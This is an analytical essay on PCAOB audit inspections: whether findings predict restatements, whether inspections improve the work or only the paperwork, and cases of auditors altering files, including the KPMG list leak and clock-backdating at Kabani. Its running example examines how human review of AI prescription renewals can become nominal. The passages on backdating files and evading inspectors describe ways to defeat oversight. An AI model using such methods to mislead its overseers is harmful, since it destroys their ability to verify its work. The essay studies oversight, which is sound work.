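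The difference probably comes from how much of each firm's work the inspectors see. If a firm has ten public clients and inspectors examine the audits of three, they see a good part of its work. At a firm the size of EY, they see only a small share. Nearly every report on a large firm also includes some deficient audits, so their presence doesn't distinguish one large firm from another. Constance and colleagues may have found a link at the Big Four because they separated the deficiencies by type.

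Investors seem to treat the reports on smaller audit firms as informative. When a listed company sells new shares, it usually has to offer them below the market price. *The Association between PCAOB Inspection Reports and Seasoned Equity Offering Discounting* found that this discount was larger at companies whose auditor was inspected every three years and had a deficient report.

Whether inspection findings predict restatements also depends on which part of the audit was deficient. *PCAOB inspection of audit firms and client financial statement restatements* (Wang, 2021), a doctoral thesis at Drexel University, used data on revenue and goodwill from 2002 to 2016. Goodwill is what a company paid for another business beyond the value of that business's identifiable assets, and its current value depends heavily on forecasts. When inspectors criticized an audit firm's work on revenue, the firm's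 clients were more likely to restate revenue. Across all clients, Wang found no such link for goodwill.

Findings about goodwill did have a link to restatements among the clients most exposed to the deficiency. The link was also stronger when inspectors said that the company's accounts had departed from accounting rules than when they criticized only the auditor's work. A plausible reason for the difference between revenue and goodwill is that an auditor can check revenue against contracts, invoices and payments, so a missing check leaves a specific place where an error could go unnoticed. With goodwill, the inspector and the auditor may just disagree about a forecast, and the company may never have to correct anything.

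### The industry's counts

The audit profession prefers a simpler comparison. In *Do PCAOB Inspection Deficiencies Signal a Firm's Audit Quality?*, Teitelbaum (2024), who works for the Center for Audit Quality, looks at the American firms that the PCAOB inspects every year. From 2009 to 2022, inspectors reviewed 4,668 of these firms' audits and found 1,451 (31 percent) deficient. Only 37 of the inspected audits led to a major restatement, which is less than 1 percent of all the inspected audits and 2.5 percent of the deficient ones.

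The count for 2025 was lower still, with only one of 312 audits leading to a restatement, according to the CAQ. That total matches the 256 Big Four audits plus those of BDO and Grant Thornton, and inspectors found 39 of these audits deficient. George Kramer suspects on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that inspectors were more lenient in 2025. If so, they would also have prompted fewer restatements.

These counts do show that a deficiency rarely leads anyone to discover serious errors in the accounts. The PCAOB (2026) itself warns in its report on KPMG that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the company's accounts are materially misstated, except where the report says that the auditor's opinion was incorrect.

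Teitelbaum goes further and writes that the inspection process confirms the auditors' opinions 99 percent of the time. That does not follow, because inspectors cannot examine the company's books. Even a clean inspection confirms little, since companies in Aobdia's sample restated the accounts in about 290 of the 2,923 audits that inspectors had passed. That figure includes minor restatements and the clients of smaller firms.

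Erica Williams, then the PCAOB's chair, made a more basic objection in October 2024: "If errors are not uncovered, there is no restatement" (Ho, *PCAOB Chair Williams Criticizes Restatements as Indicator of Audit Quality*). An auditor who misses an error is unlikely to be the one who later reports it. Williams pointed out that restatements tend to increase when companies change audit firms, as one would expect if new auditors find errors the old ones missed. The pattern is not conclusive, because companies in trouble may also be more likely to change auditors.

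Williams's objection applies to any count of restatements, including Aobdia's. If a weak auditor's errors stay hidden more often than a good auditor's, the true link between findings and errors is stronger than the recorded one.

#### How many errors stay hidden

Doxey and colleagues give the best version of the industry's case. They argue that audits exist to keep material errors out of published accounts, so audit quality should be judged by how often such errors get through. Major restatements affected about 8.5 percent of annual accounts in 2005, fewer than 5 percent by 2007, and 1 to 2 percent recently, and the companies involved tend to be small. They estimate that share-price falls around restatement announcements cost investors about 0.025 percent of the market's value in an average year, or $25 for every $100,000 invested.

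They also doubt that many errors stay hidden for long. New auditors, new finance chiefs, recessions and investors who bet against a company tend to expose bad accounts. In another study they cite, the SEC questioned companies about their filings in 6,702 cases, and only 211 restatements seemed related to its questions. Among major restatements, the error had gone uncorrected for about a year and a half on average. But that average covers only errors somebody found, so it can't show how long undiscovered errors last.

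Doxey and colleagues review several ways researchers have tried to estimate how many misstatements go undetected. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied former clients of Arthur Andersen, whose accounts came under closer scrutiny after the audit firm collapsed. They concluded that 41 percent of companies had been materially misstating their accounts before the reforms of 2002. Zakolyukina used a model of chief executives' incentives to estimate that between 2 and 22 percent of them misstate earnings each year, although the effect on share prices across the market was under 1 percent.

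Cade, Gunn and Vandenberg surveyed executives anonymously, and none admitted to financial statement fraud when asked directly. The researchers also gave executives lists of statements and asked only how many were true, so that nobody had to admit to a particular one. By comparing answers to lists with and without the statement about fraud, they estimated that fraud had occurred at 12.4 percent of companies within five years, with a margin of error from 1.2 to 23.6 percent.

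Most of these estimates are above the current rate of major restatements, but they vary too much to be used to correct that rate. The long fall in restatements is evidence that accounts have improved, since hidden errors could explain it only if companies had become much better at hiding them. It is weaker evidence that auditors have improved, because companies' own controls may have improved over the same period.

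Doxey and colleagues illustrate this difficulty with a thought experiment. One auditor approves a company's accounts without doing any work, while another approves a different company's accounts after a thorough audit. If both companies' accounts happen to be right, the two auditors have the same record of accuracy. The researchers answer that an auditor who does no work will eventually approve accounts that are wrong, and that a large enough population over enough years will reveal the true error rate. That works for the market as a whole but gives little help to someone who has to judge a particular auditor now.

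### What this means for one file and for a whole firm

Inspection findings are therefore a valid but weak sign of trouble in the accounts. The difference between 14 and 9 percent is too small to support much of a conclusion about a single audit. Even by the example's figures, treating every finding as proof of wrong accounts would be a mistake about six times out of seven. A clean inspection lowers the estimate by only about one percentage point, so it doesn't guarantee that the accounts are right.

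Small differences in restatement rates matter more across many audits. Suppose a firm performs 1,000 audits and half of them are deficient. At the example's rates, about 112 would end in a restatement. If the firm cut its deficiency rate to 25 percent and the restatement rates stayed the same, about 99 would. Thirteen fewer restatements would be worth having, although nobody could predict which companies would benefit. The calculation also assumes that the firm improved its audits and not just its audit files.

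The deficiency rate is still a crude way to compare firms, because it ignores the type of deficiency, which carries much of the information. Ten audits in which the team did not understand the client's accounting are more worrying than ten in which samples were slightly too small, because they suggest a weakness in training or supervision that probably also affects audits the inspectors did not review.

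AI oversight often has no equivalent of a restatement. When a company corrects its accounts, the correction is public, has a date and concerns a specific audit, so researchers can compare it with what inspectors found. If Dr. Lee approves a renewal that should have been stopped, the patient may feel dizzy two months later, blame something else and see a different doctor, who might never connect the dizziness to the approval. An inspector could still calculate a deficiency rate for Dr. Lee's records, but no one could repeat Aobdia's test to check whether the dangerous renewals were the ones with deficient records.

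Even a complete record of harm might not reveal nominal oversight if the AI makes few mistakes. Suppose it wrongly renews one prescription in 200, and Dr. Lee approves the first 250 patients without reading the answers. On average, slightly more than one of those renewals would be wrong. But there is a 29 percent chance that the AI would make no mistakes, and then Dr. Lee's patients would do as well as those of a physician who had read every answer.

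## Whether inspections improve the work or only the file

Inspection findings are a weak guide to whether a company's accounts are wrong, but inspections can still improve audits if auditors work more carefully because they expect one. Better work and longer notes can both lower the deficiency rate, so researchers need to measure an outcome that longer notes alone would not change.

An adverse opinion on internal controls comes close to showing that an inspection improved the audit work and not only the file. Auditors must issue one when they find a material weakness, a gap in the company's controls that could let a material error into its accounts. Suppose a company requires a manager to approve every price change. If an inspector criticizes the audit, describing this control at greater length will leave the opinion favorable, but checking 50 price changes and finding that nobody approved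 12 of them could require an adverse one. Companies may replace an auditor who issues an adverse opinion, so auditors have little reason to issue one just to look thorough.

### Opinions on internal controls

DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, used these opinions to test whether inspections change auditors' work. Big Four auditors gave adverse opinions to 10 percent of clients in 2005 but only 1.9 percent in 2010. The share also fell among clients whose accounts later proved wrong, from 19.9 to 3.8 percent, so better controls may not fully explain the decline. The SEC suspected that auditors were missing weaknesses, and in 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to concentrate on the auditing of internal controls. By 2013 they were finding deficiencies in that work in 33 percent of the Big Four audits they inspected, up from 4 percent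 in 2010.

DeFond and Lennox's 2015 draft covers 13,933 opinions for fiscal years 2010 to 2013, of which 409 were adverse. The researchers matched each opinion to the rate of internal control deficiencies in the audit firm's latest inspection report. Their model removes lasting differences between firms and changes that affected all firms in the same year. Grant Thornton's deficiency rate, for example, rose from 3 to 48 percent over the period, while McGladrey's rose only from 6 to 9 percent. If criticism changes auditors' work, adverse opinions should increase more at firms like Grant Thornton than at firms like McGladrey.

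Across the whole sample, inspections improved auditors' work. When the deficiency rate rises from 2.7 percent (the 10th percentile) to 38.5 percent (the 90th), the predicted chance of an adverse opinion rises from 2.0 to 5.2 percent. A firm with 1,000 clients would issue 32 more adverse opinions. Deficiencies in other parts of the audit had no such effect, which suggests that auditors corrected what inspectors had criticized rather than just becoming harsher.

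Auditors write the opinions themselves, so the researchers also used restatements as evidence from another source that the clients deserved them. After more critical inspections, auditors issued more adverse opinions to companies that later had to correct their accounts for the same year. If auditors had issued the extra adverse opinions at random, the link between adverse opinions and restatements should have weakened. There was no sign that it did, but it did not strengthen either. Auditors may therefore have become more willing to call a weakness material without getting better at finding weaknesses. Even that would change what investors learn about a company, which longer working papers alone would not do.

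Audit fees also rose after critical inspections, but the increase was significant only at firms that the PCAOB inspects every year. DeFond and Lennox take the increase as a sign of costly improvements. The fees are weaker evidence than the opinions because writing longer notes also takes time, which auditors may charge to clients.

The effective sample is smaller than the number of opinions suggests, because eight firms issued 94 percent of them and the study used only four inspection reports for each of those firms. But the main result held separately among the 94 smaller firms, which makes a coincidence at a few large firms less likely. Even after the improvement, Big Four auditors in 2013 gave favorable opinions to 91 percent of the clients whose accounts later proved wrong.

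### What happens to an audit after a finding

Aobdia (2018), in *The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process*, followed individual audits using the PCAOB's confidential data. Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* (2018) gives the main figures. In the year after a finding, the audit team spent 9 percent more hours on that client, compared with uninspected audits. Partners' hours rose by 20 percent. Two years after the inspection, these clients restated their financial statements less often. The biggest gains came where the PCAOB had also criticized the firm's quality control.

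Aobdia argues that partners would not spend so much more time on an audit if the findings were only about documentation. But partners could also spend that time reading and signing more documentation. The fall in restatements is better evidence that inspections improve the work, since extra documentation does not make a company's accounts more accurate.

Passing an inspection, as most audits did, had the opposite effect. The quality of the client's financial reporting fell the following year, and the auditors' hours fell the year after that. One likely reason is that an audit that has just passed is less likely to be inspected again the next year. Auditors who specialized in the client's industry did not cut back, perhaps because their clients expect more than the minimum.

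Some of this could be regression to the mean. If inspectors catch an audit in an unusually bad year, the next year will probably be better whether or not they intervene, and an audit that passes in an unusually good year will probably get worse. But Aobdia also found that auditors put more work into uninspected audits when the same partner or office had received a finding elsewhere, which regression to the mean explains less well.

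Audit firms' internal inspections produce a similar cycle. Aobdia and Petacchi found that teams made extra effort when they expected an inspection, then dropped it once they received a good rating. This deterrence lasts only while auditors expect another inspection soon. Aobdia suggests choosing more audits at random to make inspections harder to predict.

Firms as a whole also seem to respond to inspections only when the results get worse. Abbott, Boland and colleagues (2025), in *The Association between PCAOB Revenue-Deficient Audit Engagements and Revenue Quality*, found that when inspectors identified more audits with revenue deficiencies at a Big Four firm, the quality of its clients' revenue figures improved the next year, but not when they identified fewer. If this still holds, the Big Four's low deficiency rates in 2025 gave them less reason to improve further, whatever caused the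 fall.

### Auditors that inspectors cannot reach

None of these studies can show how American auditors would behave without inspections, because everyone who audits a public company in the United States is subject to them. Foreign auditors offer a better comparison, because the PCAOB is supposed to inspect those whose clients sell shares in the United States, but some governments block the inspections.

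Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors in countries that allow inspections with auditors in countries that forbid them. The auditors open to inspection reported more material weaknesses and issued more going-concern opinions (warnings that a company may not survive). The two groups had not differed in this way before inspections began. Lamoreaux found the effect in countries with and without a local audit regulator.

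This is some of the best evidence for deterrence because it concerns the possibility of inspection rather than the response to a particular finding. However, countries that keep the PCAOB out may have changed in other ways over the same years. The extra material weaknesses are more convincing than the extra going-concern warnings, which are hard to interpret because Aobdia's earlier work linked deficient audits to warnings that did not come true.

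The benefit also extended to audits that the PCAOB does not inspect. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied companies in 55 countries that had no American listing but used an auditor registered with the PCAOB. Their audits improved after the auditor's first inspection, by more than they had under the threat of inspection alone. Padding these files would not help an auditor impress the PCAOB, so better training or methods across the firm would explain the improvement more easily.

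Companies' access to money also improved. Shroff (2019), in *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections*, compared non-American companies whose auditors were inspected by the PCAOB with similar companies whose auditors were not. After an auditor received a report with no deficiencies, its clients raised additional outside capital worth 1.4 percent of their assets and increased investment by 0.5 percent of assets. The effects were larger in countries where no local regulator inspected auditors. Shroff's earlier summary, *Credible Financial Statements Help Firms Raise Financing and Increase Investment* (2015), warned that the results might not carry over to the United States, where regulation is stronger.

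Shroff's result shows that lenders and investors trusted the inspected auditors more, but that trust could have been misplaced. Auditors do not control investors' decisions, but investors were reacting to an inspection report, and better paperwork could produce a clean report and cheaper capital without improving the audit. The same problem affects *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015), which found that share prices responded more strongly to companies' earnings news after the PCAOB began inspecting their auditors.

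### What inspectors and auditors report

Hanlon and Shroff (2022), in *Insights into auditor public oversight boards*, surveyed 170 inspectors from 20 countries, about 27 percent of the inspection staff at the participating regulators. The inspectors reported how often auditors responded to their feedback in various ways.

| Auditors' response | Inspectors who see it frequently or very frequently |
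|---|---|
| More documentation | 86% |
| Training across the firm | 83% |
| More testing | 64% |
| More scrutiny of management's estimates | 64% |
| Changes to the firm's own review of audit quality | 62% |
| Removing weaker partners from public-company audits | 39% |

Even inspectors, who have reason to believe in their work, report increases in documentation more often than increases in testing. They may also overestimate both, so Hanlon and Shroff compared their answers with companies' accounts. After inspections began, abnormal accruals fell more in countries where inspectors reported more testing, but also in countries where they reported more documentation. Documentation and real work may go together, since an auditor who has to explain a conclusion may notice that the evidence for it is weak.

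Eighty percent of the inspectors agreed that auditors respond because they want to avoid criticism in the inspection report, and 74 percent agreed that they want to reduce the risk of enforcement and fines. International data give this some support. In *Establishment of National Public Audit Oversight Boards*, Carson, Lamoreaux and colleagues (2025) examined how countries set up audit regulators. Amsterdam Business School's summary of the research, *Auditing the auditors*, reports that audit quality rose after countries created the regulators, with some evidence that publishing findings and enforcing the rules contributed.

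Westermann, Cohen and Trompeter (2019), in *PCAOB Inspections*, collected 55 surveys and 20 interviews from auditors of different ranks and firms between 2012 and 2017. The auditors described excessive documentation and a box-ticking approach that left less room for critical thinking. Some felt that the emphasis on audit process had weakened auditors' knowledge of the accounting rules. Despite these drawbacks, they thought that inspections had improved audits.

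*US Auditors' Perceptions of the PCAOB Inspection Process* (Johnson, Keune and Winchel, 2019) reports interviews with 20 experienced auditors. They said that wanting a clean inspection report had substantially changed their procedures and quality control. They complied because they feared enforcement, not because they shared the PCAOB's view of a good audit. People in that position have a motive to satisfy the inspector with as little effort as they can.

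For *Public Oversight of Audit Firms*, Dowling, Knechel and Moroney (2018) interviewed audit partners and regulators in Australia. Firms had made more checklists mandatory so that inspectors could see that staff were complying. Some partners worried that firms were designing audits to reduce the risk of a bad inspection and not necessarily to improve quality. A checklist makes files more uniform and can help by reminding someone to do a test. But once everyone has to fill it in, an inspector can learn little from a tick about whether the test took place.

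The interviews show that some auditors write for the inspector, but not how much of an audit this takes up. The samples are small, and the Australian interviews concern a different regulator. Auditors may also resent the people who grade them. *A multi-method analysis of the PCAOB's relationship with the audit profession* reports that large firms that used more negative language in their published replies to the PCAOB later had more findings that led to restatements, which is a reason to discount some of the complaints.

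Documentation demands may even discourage better work. In a 2025 speech, *Audit Regulations 2025 & Beyond*, a member of the PCAOB's Board described a hypothetical firm that uses an AI tool to test every entry in a company's journal instead of a sample. Inspectors ask for so much detail about the tool that the firm goes back to sampling. The speaker had opposed several of the Board's rules and gave no actual example, but the incentive is plausible.

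The studies suggest that inspections improve some of the real work and also produce a lot of extra paperwork. The evidence for real improvement is strongest where inspectors have criticized a specific procedure and the result shows up outside the file, and weakest for audits that have just passed.

### Finding such an outcome for AI review

To find out whether inspecting Dr. Lee's records improves the review of prescription renewals, a regulator would similarly need an outcome that Dr. Lee cannot change by writing better notes. The override rate, the share of renewals that Dr. Lee changes or rejects, is not enough by itself. Rejecting a renewal takes some effort, because somebody has to contact the patient, but Dr. Lee could still reject a few at random to look strict.

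The pharmacist's catches would be more informative, because the pharmacist works independently and may notice a dangerous combination of drugs that Dr. Lee missed. Suppose that 12 in every 1,000 renewals are dangerous and that the pharmacist catches every one that Dr. Lee lets through. An inspector then criticizes Dr. Lee's notes. The table shows what could happen over the next 1,000 renewals.

| | Renewals Dr. Lee rejects | Renewals the pharmacist stops |
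|---|---|---|
| Before the inspection | 2 | 10 |
| Dr. Lee starts reading the patients' answers | 9 | 3 |
| Dr. Lee only writes longer notes | 2 | 10 |
| Dr. Lee also rejects 10 renewals at random | 12 | about 10 |

Reading the answers is the only response that reduces the number of errors reaching the pharmacist. The override rate alone would have made random rejection look like the best response. Real pharmacists also miss errors, so a regulator would have to check that they had not become less careful over the same period.

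Errors that the company later finds in its own AI could serve a similar purpose. If Doctronic discovered that its system had misread the dose of one drug for two weeks in March, an inspector could count how many of the affected renewals physicians had stopped at the time. Like a restatement, the discovery would identify specific cases that a reviewer should have caught. It would also depend on the company being willing to look for the error and report it. In other fields, successful appeals could identify such cases, for example when an official refuses benefits on an AI's recommendation and a tribunal overturns the refusal. But appeals miss everyone who accepts a wrong decision, and they rarely reveal mistakes in a person's favor.

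These outcomes would not show which kind of nominal oversight is occurring. If Dr. Lee has no power to hold a renewal, the pharmacist will keep stopping ten renewals no matter how closely Dr. Lee reads them.

They also need large samples. Doctronic's first 250 patients would include only about three dangerous renewals at the rate in the example, and DeFond and Lennox needed almost 14,000 opinions to obtain 409 adverse ones. A regulator could pool results from many physicians, but it would learn whether inspections improve review across the program, not whether Dr. Lee reads the answers.

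## Audit files completed or altered after the event

Auditors who expect an inspection can do more work or write fuller notes before they issue their opinion. They can also change the file after investors have the opinion, and an inspector may then pass an audit that would have failed on its original file. Such cases are a good test of how far an inspector can rely on a file, because the file changed while the work behind the published opinion stayed the same.

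### The rule on late changes

Under the PCAOB's AS 1215, before an auditor releases a report, the team must have performed every necessary procedure and gathered enough evidence, and the partner in charge and the other supervisors must have finished their reviews. After the release, the team has 14 days to assemble the file, ending on the documentation completion date. After that date nobody may remove anything from the file, and any addition must carry a date, a name and a reason.

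Suppose an auditor releases a report on March 2. The file must be final by March 16. If a manager notices on April 5 that a letter from the company's bank is missing, the manager may add it, with a note giving the date and explaining why it is late. If the manager finds an embarrassing memo in the file, the memo has to stay there.

During the assembly period, the ban on removing papers does not apply yet, so an audit team can rewrite a memo and throw away the earlier version. The main safeguard is that the team does not know whether anyone will read the file. The PCAOB generally announces an inspection and gets access to the files only after the documentation completion date, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2024).

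### From 45 days to 14

The assembly period used to be 45 days. The PCAOB chose that figure in 2004, when firms relied more on paper and needed time to copy, collate and file it. In May 2024 it adopted the 14-day limit in *General Responsibilities of the Auditor in Conducting an Audit* (2024), a wider revision of its standards. Audit software had made the longer period unnecessary for most firms, and the PCAOB wanted to reduce "the window of opportunity for improper alteration" and be able to start inspections sooner.

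The PCAOB also reasoned that even honest auditors find it hard to recall and describe a procedure long after they performed it, so a file assembled late is more likely to contain gaps and mistakes.

Many firms already closed their files faster than the rule required. The PCAOB's staff found that some American firms in the six largest global networks closed their files within 10 days, while others allowed 30 to 45. Some foreign firms in those networks had limits as short as two days. Smaller firms generally allowed the full 45 days, and a few still used paper.

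Some commenters on the proposal objected that a tighter deadline could make audits worse because accounting had become more complex and firms were short of staff. The PCAOB replied that auditors have to resolve complex matters before they release the report, which leaves only the filing for afterwards. Others worried about computer failures and about small firms with older systems. Two investor groups wanted a two-day limit, but the PCAOB thought a brief technical problem could then cause a firm to break the rule by accident.

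The 14-day limit was still in force in late 2026. In August 2025 the PCAOB (2025) postponed a new standard on firms' quality control, and several related rules, until December 15, 2026. The postponement did not affect the 14-day limit, which the PCAOB had adopted on the same day in May 2024 as the quality control standard, but in a separate decision. For firms that audit more than 100 public companies, the limit covers audits of financial years that began on or after December 15, 2024. Smaller firms got another year, so the limit will first apply to their calendar-year audits for 2026, with reports due in 2027. The PCAOB's current agenda, *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, includes no project to change the limit.

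A shorter assembly period turns some edits that used to be allowed into violations, but it doesn't help an inspector notice them. Files can also still be altered between the deadline and the inspection, a gap that can last for months unless the PCAOB does begin its inspections sooner.

### KPMG and the leaked inspection list

In 2016, some KPMG staff knew which audits the PCAOB would inspect while the files were still open. This created something close to a natural experiment on the effect of late editing. The SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019) sets out the facts, which KPMG admitted in the settlement.

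In its 2013 inspections, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of 50 KPMG audits, or 46 percent, up from 34 percent a year earlier. KPMG then hired a PCAOB official who had worked on its inspections of KPMG. The official arrived in May 2015 with confidential documents, including the list of KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect that year.

When the 2015 list arrived, KPMG had already locked all but two of the files, so staff could not edit them freely. The SEC reported that nobody appears to have changed any in response. But locking the files did not prevent staff from using the list to prepare for inspections. The former official told some partners why the PCAOB had picked their audits, so that they could prepare better answers, and helped one large team get ready. KPMG believed that its auditors' answers significantly affected whether inspectors found deficiencies, and its training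 materials stressed giving the "best first answer".

On March 28, 2016, a PCAOB employee who had recently been passed over for promotion read the names of 13 KPMG clients over the phone to a former colleague who by then worked at KPMG. KPMG had released its reports on all 13, but the 45 days for completing the audit files had not yet passed.

Seven of the 13 were banks in a KPMG program that gave audit teams extra help with the allowance for loan losses, a bank's estimate of how much its borrowers will fail to repay. The estimate depends heavily on judgment, and the PCAOB had often criticized how KPMG audited it. Over the next few weeks, staff from KPMG's national office went through the seven banks' files and suggested edits, and the audit teams decided which ones to make. To hide the purpose, a partner told colleagues that the review was routine and covered all 35 banks in the program.

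The PCAOB's 2016 inspections then produced no comments on KPMG's auditing of the general loan loss allowance. The PCAOB designated two of the reviewed audits as "positive quality events", meaning it wanted to find out what had made them so good. After KPMG reported the leak, the PCAOB inspected KPMG's audits of ten other banks to replace those KPMG had known about in advance. It found deficiencies in the auditing of the allowance at six of them.

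| | Banks on the leaked list | Replacement banks |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | 7 | 10 |
| KPMG knew of the inspection while the file was open | Yes | No |
| Audits with a deficiency in the loan loss allowance | 0 | 6 |

Chance is an unlikely explanation for this difference. Six of the 17 audits were deficient. If chance had decided which six, all of them would have been among the ten replacement banks 1.7 percent of the time (210 of 12,376 equally likely arrangements). Including splits as lopsided in the other direction raises the figure to 3.5 percent.

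The numbers are so small that one audit could change the result a lot. The result for the leaked list covers only the general allowance, which is for groups of loans, while the result for the replacement banks covers the whole allowance, including amounts set aside for particular loans already in trouble. If inspectors had criticized those amounts at one of the seven banks, the 1.7 percent would become 8 percent. The calculation also assumes that inspectors examined the allowance at all seven. Outsiders cannot check, because the PCAOB had not published the 2016 results when KPMG reported the leak, and it then withheld them.

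Even if the difference was not due to chance, the edits may not account for all of it. The two groups were different banks, and the replacements may have had riskier loans. The seven banks' auditors had received extra help from KPMG's program, some of it before they released their reports, so their audits may have been better even before the edits. The SEC did not report how many of the ten replacements were in the same program. Inspectors may also have looked harder at the replacements because they knew by then that KPMG had cheated. Because KPMG knew who would face an inspection, it could also have prepared the seven teams for their interviews, as it did with some teams in 2015.

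The partner who oversaw KPMG's dealings with inspectors seems to have attributed much of the drop in deficiencies to the leaked list. According to the SEC, this partner worried that if KPMG could not get the list again the following year, the deficiencies might return and the firm would struggle to explain why. The partner would have had less reason to worry if they had believed that KPMG's audits had improved that much.

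Advance knowledge probably improved the inspection results, through some mix of edited files and prepared answers. The SEC did not describe the edits. Some may have clarified work the auditors had done, and others may have concealed that work was missing. Either way, the edits came too late to affect the opinions investors were using. Experienced inspectors nonetheless picked out two of the audits as examples to learn from.

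The present 14-day limit would have made this much harder, because by March 28 it would have closed the file of any audit whose report came out before March 14. KPMG now locks its electronic files within two business days of issuing a report.

In 2017 the same PCAOB employee passed on a list of 47 KPMG clients while the audits were still in progress, so this time KPMG could have changed the audits as well as the files. Investors in those 47 companies might even have benefited, but the inspections would have revealed little about KPMG's other clients, whose auditors had received no warning. The plan failed when one of the partners KPMG's staff had warned suspected that the information was confidential. The partner's concerns reached KPMG's leaders, who told the PCAOB.

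### Files changed after the deadline

The KPMG files were still open under the rules. Other auditors have changed files after the deadline and hidden the changes. In most known cases, they wrote missing papers and put false dates on them.

The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of the Application of Kabani & Company, Inc* (2017), which upheld the PCAOB's penalties against a small firm in Los Angeles. In June 2008 the PCAOB told the firm to expect an inspection, and the firm's staff began what their emails called a "PCAOB Cleanup". On October 12 they learned which audits the inspectors would examine, and the firm's founder ordered everyone to work 12 hours a day until the inspectors arrived on October 20.

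The files for the three audits in the case should have been final between 12 and 23 weeks before the inspection. The firm's time records show that staff spent hundreds of hours on those audits between the deadlines and the inspection. When a reviewer at the firm copied one file in mid-September, it held 158 documents and had no supporting papers for 13 of the client's 38 subsidiaries. The version the PCAOB later received contained 1,104 working papers, including 446 for those 13 subsidiaries.

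Staff also backdated documents. They set computer clocks back, opened each document, made a trivial change such as adding a blank line, and saved it, so that it appeared to predate the deadline. As a result, 92 documents had a last-modified time earlier than their creation time, which is impossible if the clock is right.

The sign-offs were false too. In one file, all 372 papers were marked as completed by staff and reviewed by two partners on March 26, 2008, but an earlier copy of the file, from October 2008, had no review marks. According to the sign-offs in another file, everyone had finished on June 10, two days before the firm released its report. Fax marks on ten bank letters confirming the client's balances showed that they arrived after June 13, so the firm did not yet have them when the partners supposedly reviewed them.

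An inspector could have found that contradiction by comparing the sign-off dates with the fax marks. Nobody seems to have done so during the inspection, probably because an inspector who finds the expected letter in the file has little reason to check when it arrived.

#### A memo written the night before

Alterations can also be small. Smyth and Stewart describe a case at McGladrey & Pullen, a much larger firm, in which three auditors were preparing for an inspection due on December 6, 2010. A few days before it, they noticed that the file for an opinion they had issued earlier that year lacked a signed engagement letter, a cash flow worksheet and a memo on the fair value of some financial instruments.

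One of them drafted the memo on the evening of December 5, and the partner approved it and put it in the file. On the morning of the inspection, another printed the worksheet, added tick marks by hand to show that someone had checked the figures, and dated it March 6. The client sent a newly signed engagement letter the same morning. The partner stated on a PCAOB form that nobody had changed the file since its completion date.

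The PCAOB did not fault the audit opinion. The auditors may well have considered fair value properly in the spring and never written it down. Since an oral explanation alone doesn't count as proof, even auditors who have done the work have a motive to forge a record. An inspector who discovers the forgery knows that the auditors are dishonest about their files, but not whether they tested the figures. The rules allowed the auditors to add the memo late, with its true date and a reason.

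#### Repeat offenders

Staff at Raines & Fischer, a New York audit firm, backdated sign-offs in audit files and changed their computer clocks before an inspection in 2020 and again in 2022, according to King & Spalding's *PCAOB Sanctions Firm and Three Partners for Attempting to Deceive Inspection Staff* (2024). The PCAOB revoked the firm's registration and fined it $200,000.

Heber Maughan, an audit partner, gave inspectors altered files for five audits during inspections in 2020 and 2023, according to the PCAOB (2025). When the PCAOB's enforcement staff opened an investigation, Maughan gave them the same files, plus altered files for three more audits, with some changes made over two years after the deadlines. The PCAOB barred Maughan permanently. It set the fine at $10,000 instead of $75,000 because of Maughan's finances. Inspectors probably did not recognize the altered files in 2020,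 since Maughan was able to submit altered files again in 2023.

### How the alterations came to light

In the cases where the published accounts explain the discovery, the first warning came from someone inside the firm.

| Case | What people changed | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| KPMG, 2016 and 2017 | Edited files in 2016 during the assembly period, using a leaked list | A partner's suspicions about the 2017 leak |
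| Kabani, 2008 | Added and rewrote papers, backdated sign-offs, set clocks back | A former reviewer contacted the PCAOB about a year after the inspection |
| McGladrey, 2010 | Wrote a missing memo, backdated a worksheet | Not published |
| Raines & Fischer, 2020 and 2022 | Wrote new papers, backdated sign-offs, changed clocks | Not published |
| Maughan, 2020 and 2023 | Wrote and changed papers, backdated sign-offs | Not published |

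The Kabani reviewer had taken part in the cleanup and had kept copies of two of the three files from before staff finished changing them. The PCAOB's investigators compared these copies with the firm's final versions, then examined the metadata, which records who created or changed each document and when. They found 156 documents created or changed after the deadlines. The metadata had existed during the 2008 inspection, but nobody studied it until after a tip. The PCAOB later punished the reviewer too, partly for backdating.

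In April 2016, 24 days after KPMG's staff received the leaked list of 13 clients, the PCAOB's staff warned about altered audit files in Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 14. According to Accounting Today's *PCAOB Warns Auditors against Improperly Altering Documents*, the staff had recently found evidence that auditors created documents shortly before or during inspections, backdated them and handed them over without comment. The firms were American and foreign, and some belonged to global networks. The staff urged anyone who learned of such changes to report them.

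#### Why the known cases cannot give a rate

The share of audit files altered before an inspection can't be worked out from the number of punished auditors. The PCAOB's *Enforcement Spotlight*, which covers cases up to about early 2017, counts 33 disciplinary orders for failing to cooperate with inspections and 28 related to investigations. A majority involved altered documents, but the page doesn't separate these from the rest. One order can also cover several audits, as Maughan's does, and several orders can concern the same audit.

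A bigger difficulty is that a successfully altered file looks like a good one. Suppose the PCAOB knows of 30 altered files. The total would be 60 if it learns of half of all alterations, but 1,500 if it learns of one in 50. Nobody knows which total is closer to the truth, because the chance of discovery depends on whether a colleague objects, keeps copies or leaves on bad terms.

The count also depends on how hard regulators look. The PCAOB made altered files a higher priority for its enforcement staff after finding new cases, so more orders in the following years would not have meant that more auditors were cheating. The known cases may also overrepresent clumsy work, because a partner who rewrites one memo alone creates no witnesses, unlike a firm that involves its whole staff in changing a thousand papers.

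The PCAOB could estimate part of the rate by taking a random sample of files and checking the metadata of every document in them. This would catch changes made after the deadline and some crude attempts to disguise them by setting a computer's clock to a false time. It would miss edits during the assembly period, which the rules allow, and papers newly typed on a computer whose clock was already wrong. The known cases show that auditors at firms of very different sizes have altered files, and that inspectors can read an altered file without noticing.

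### Late changes to records of AI review

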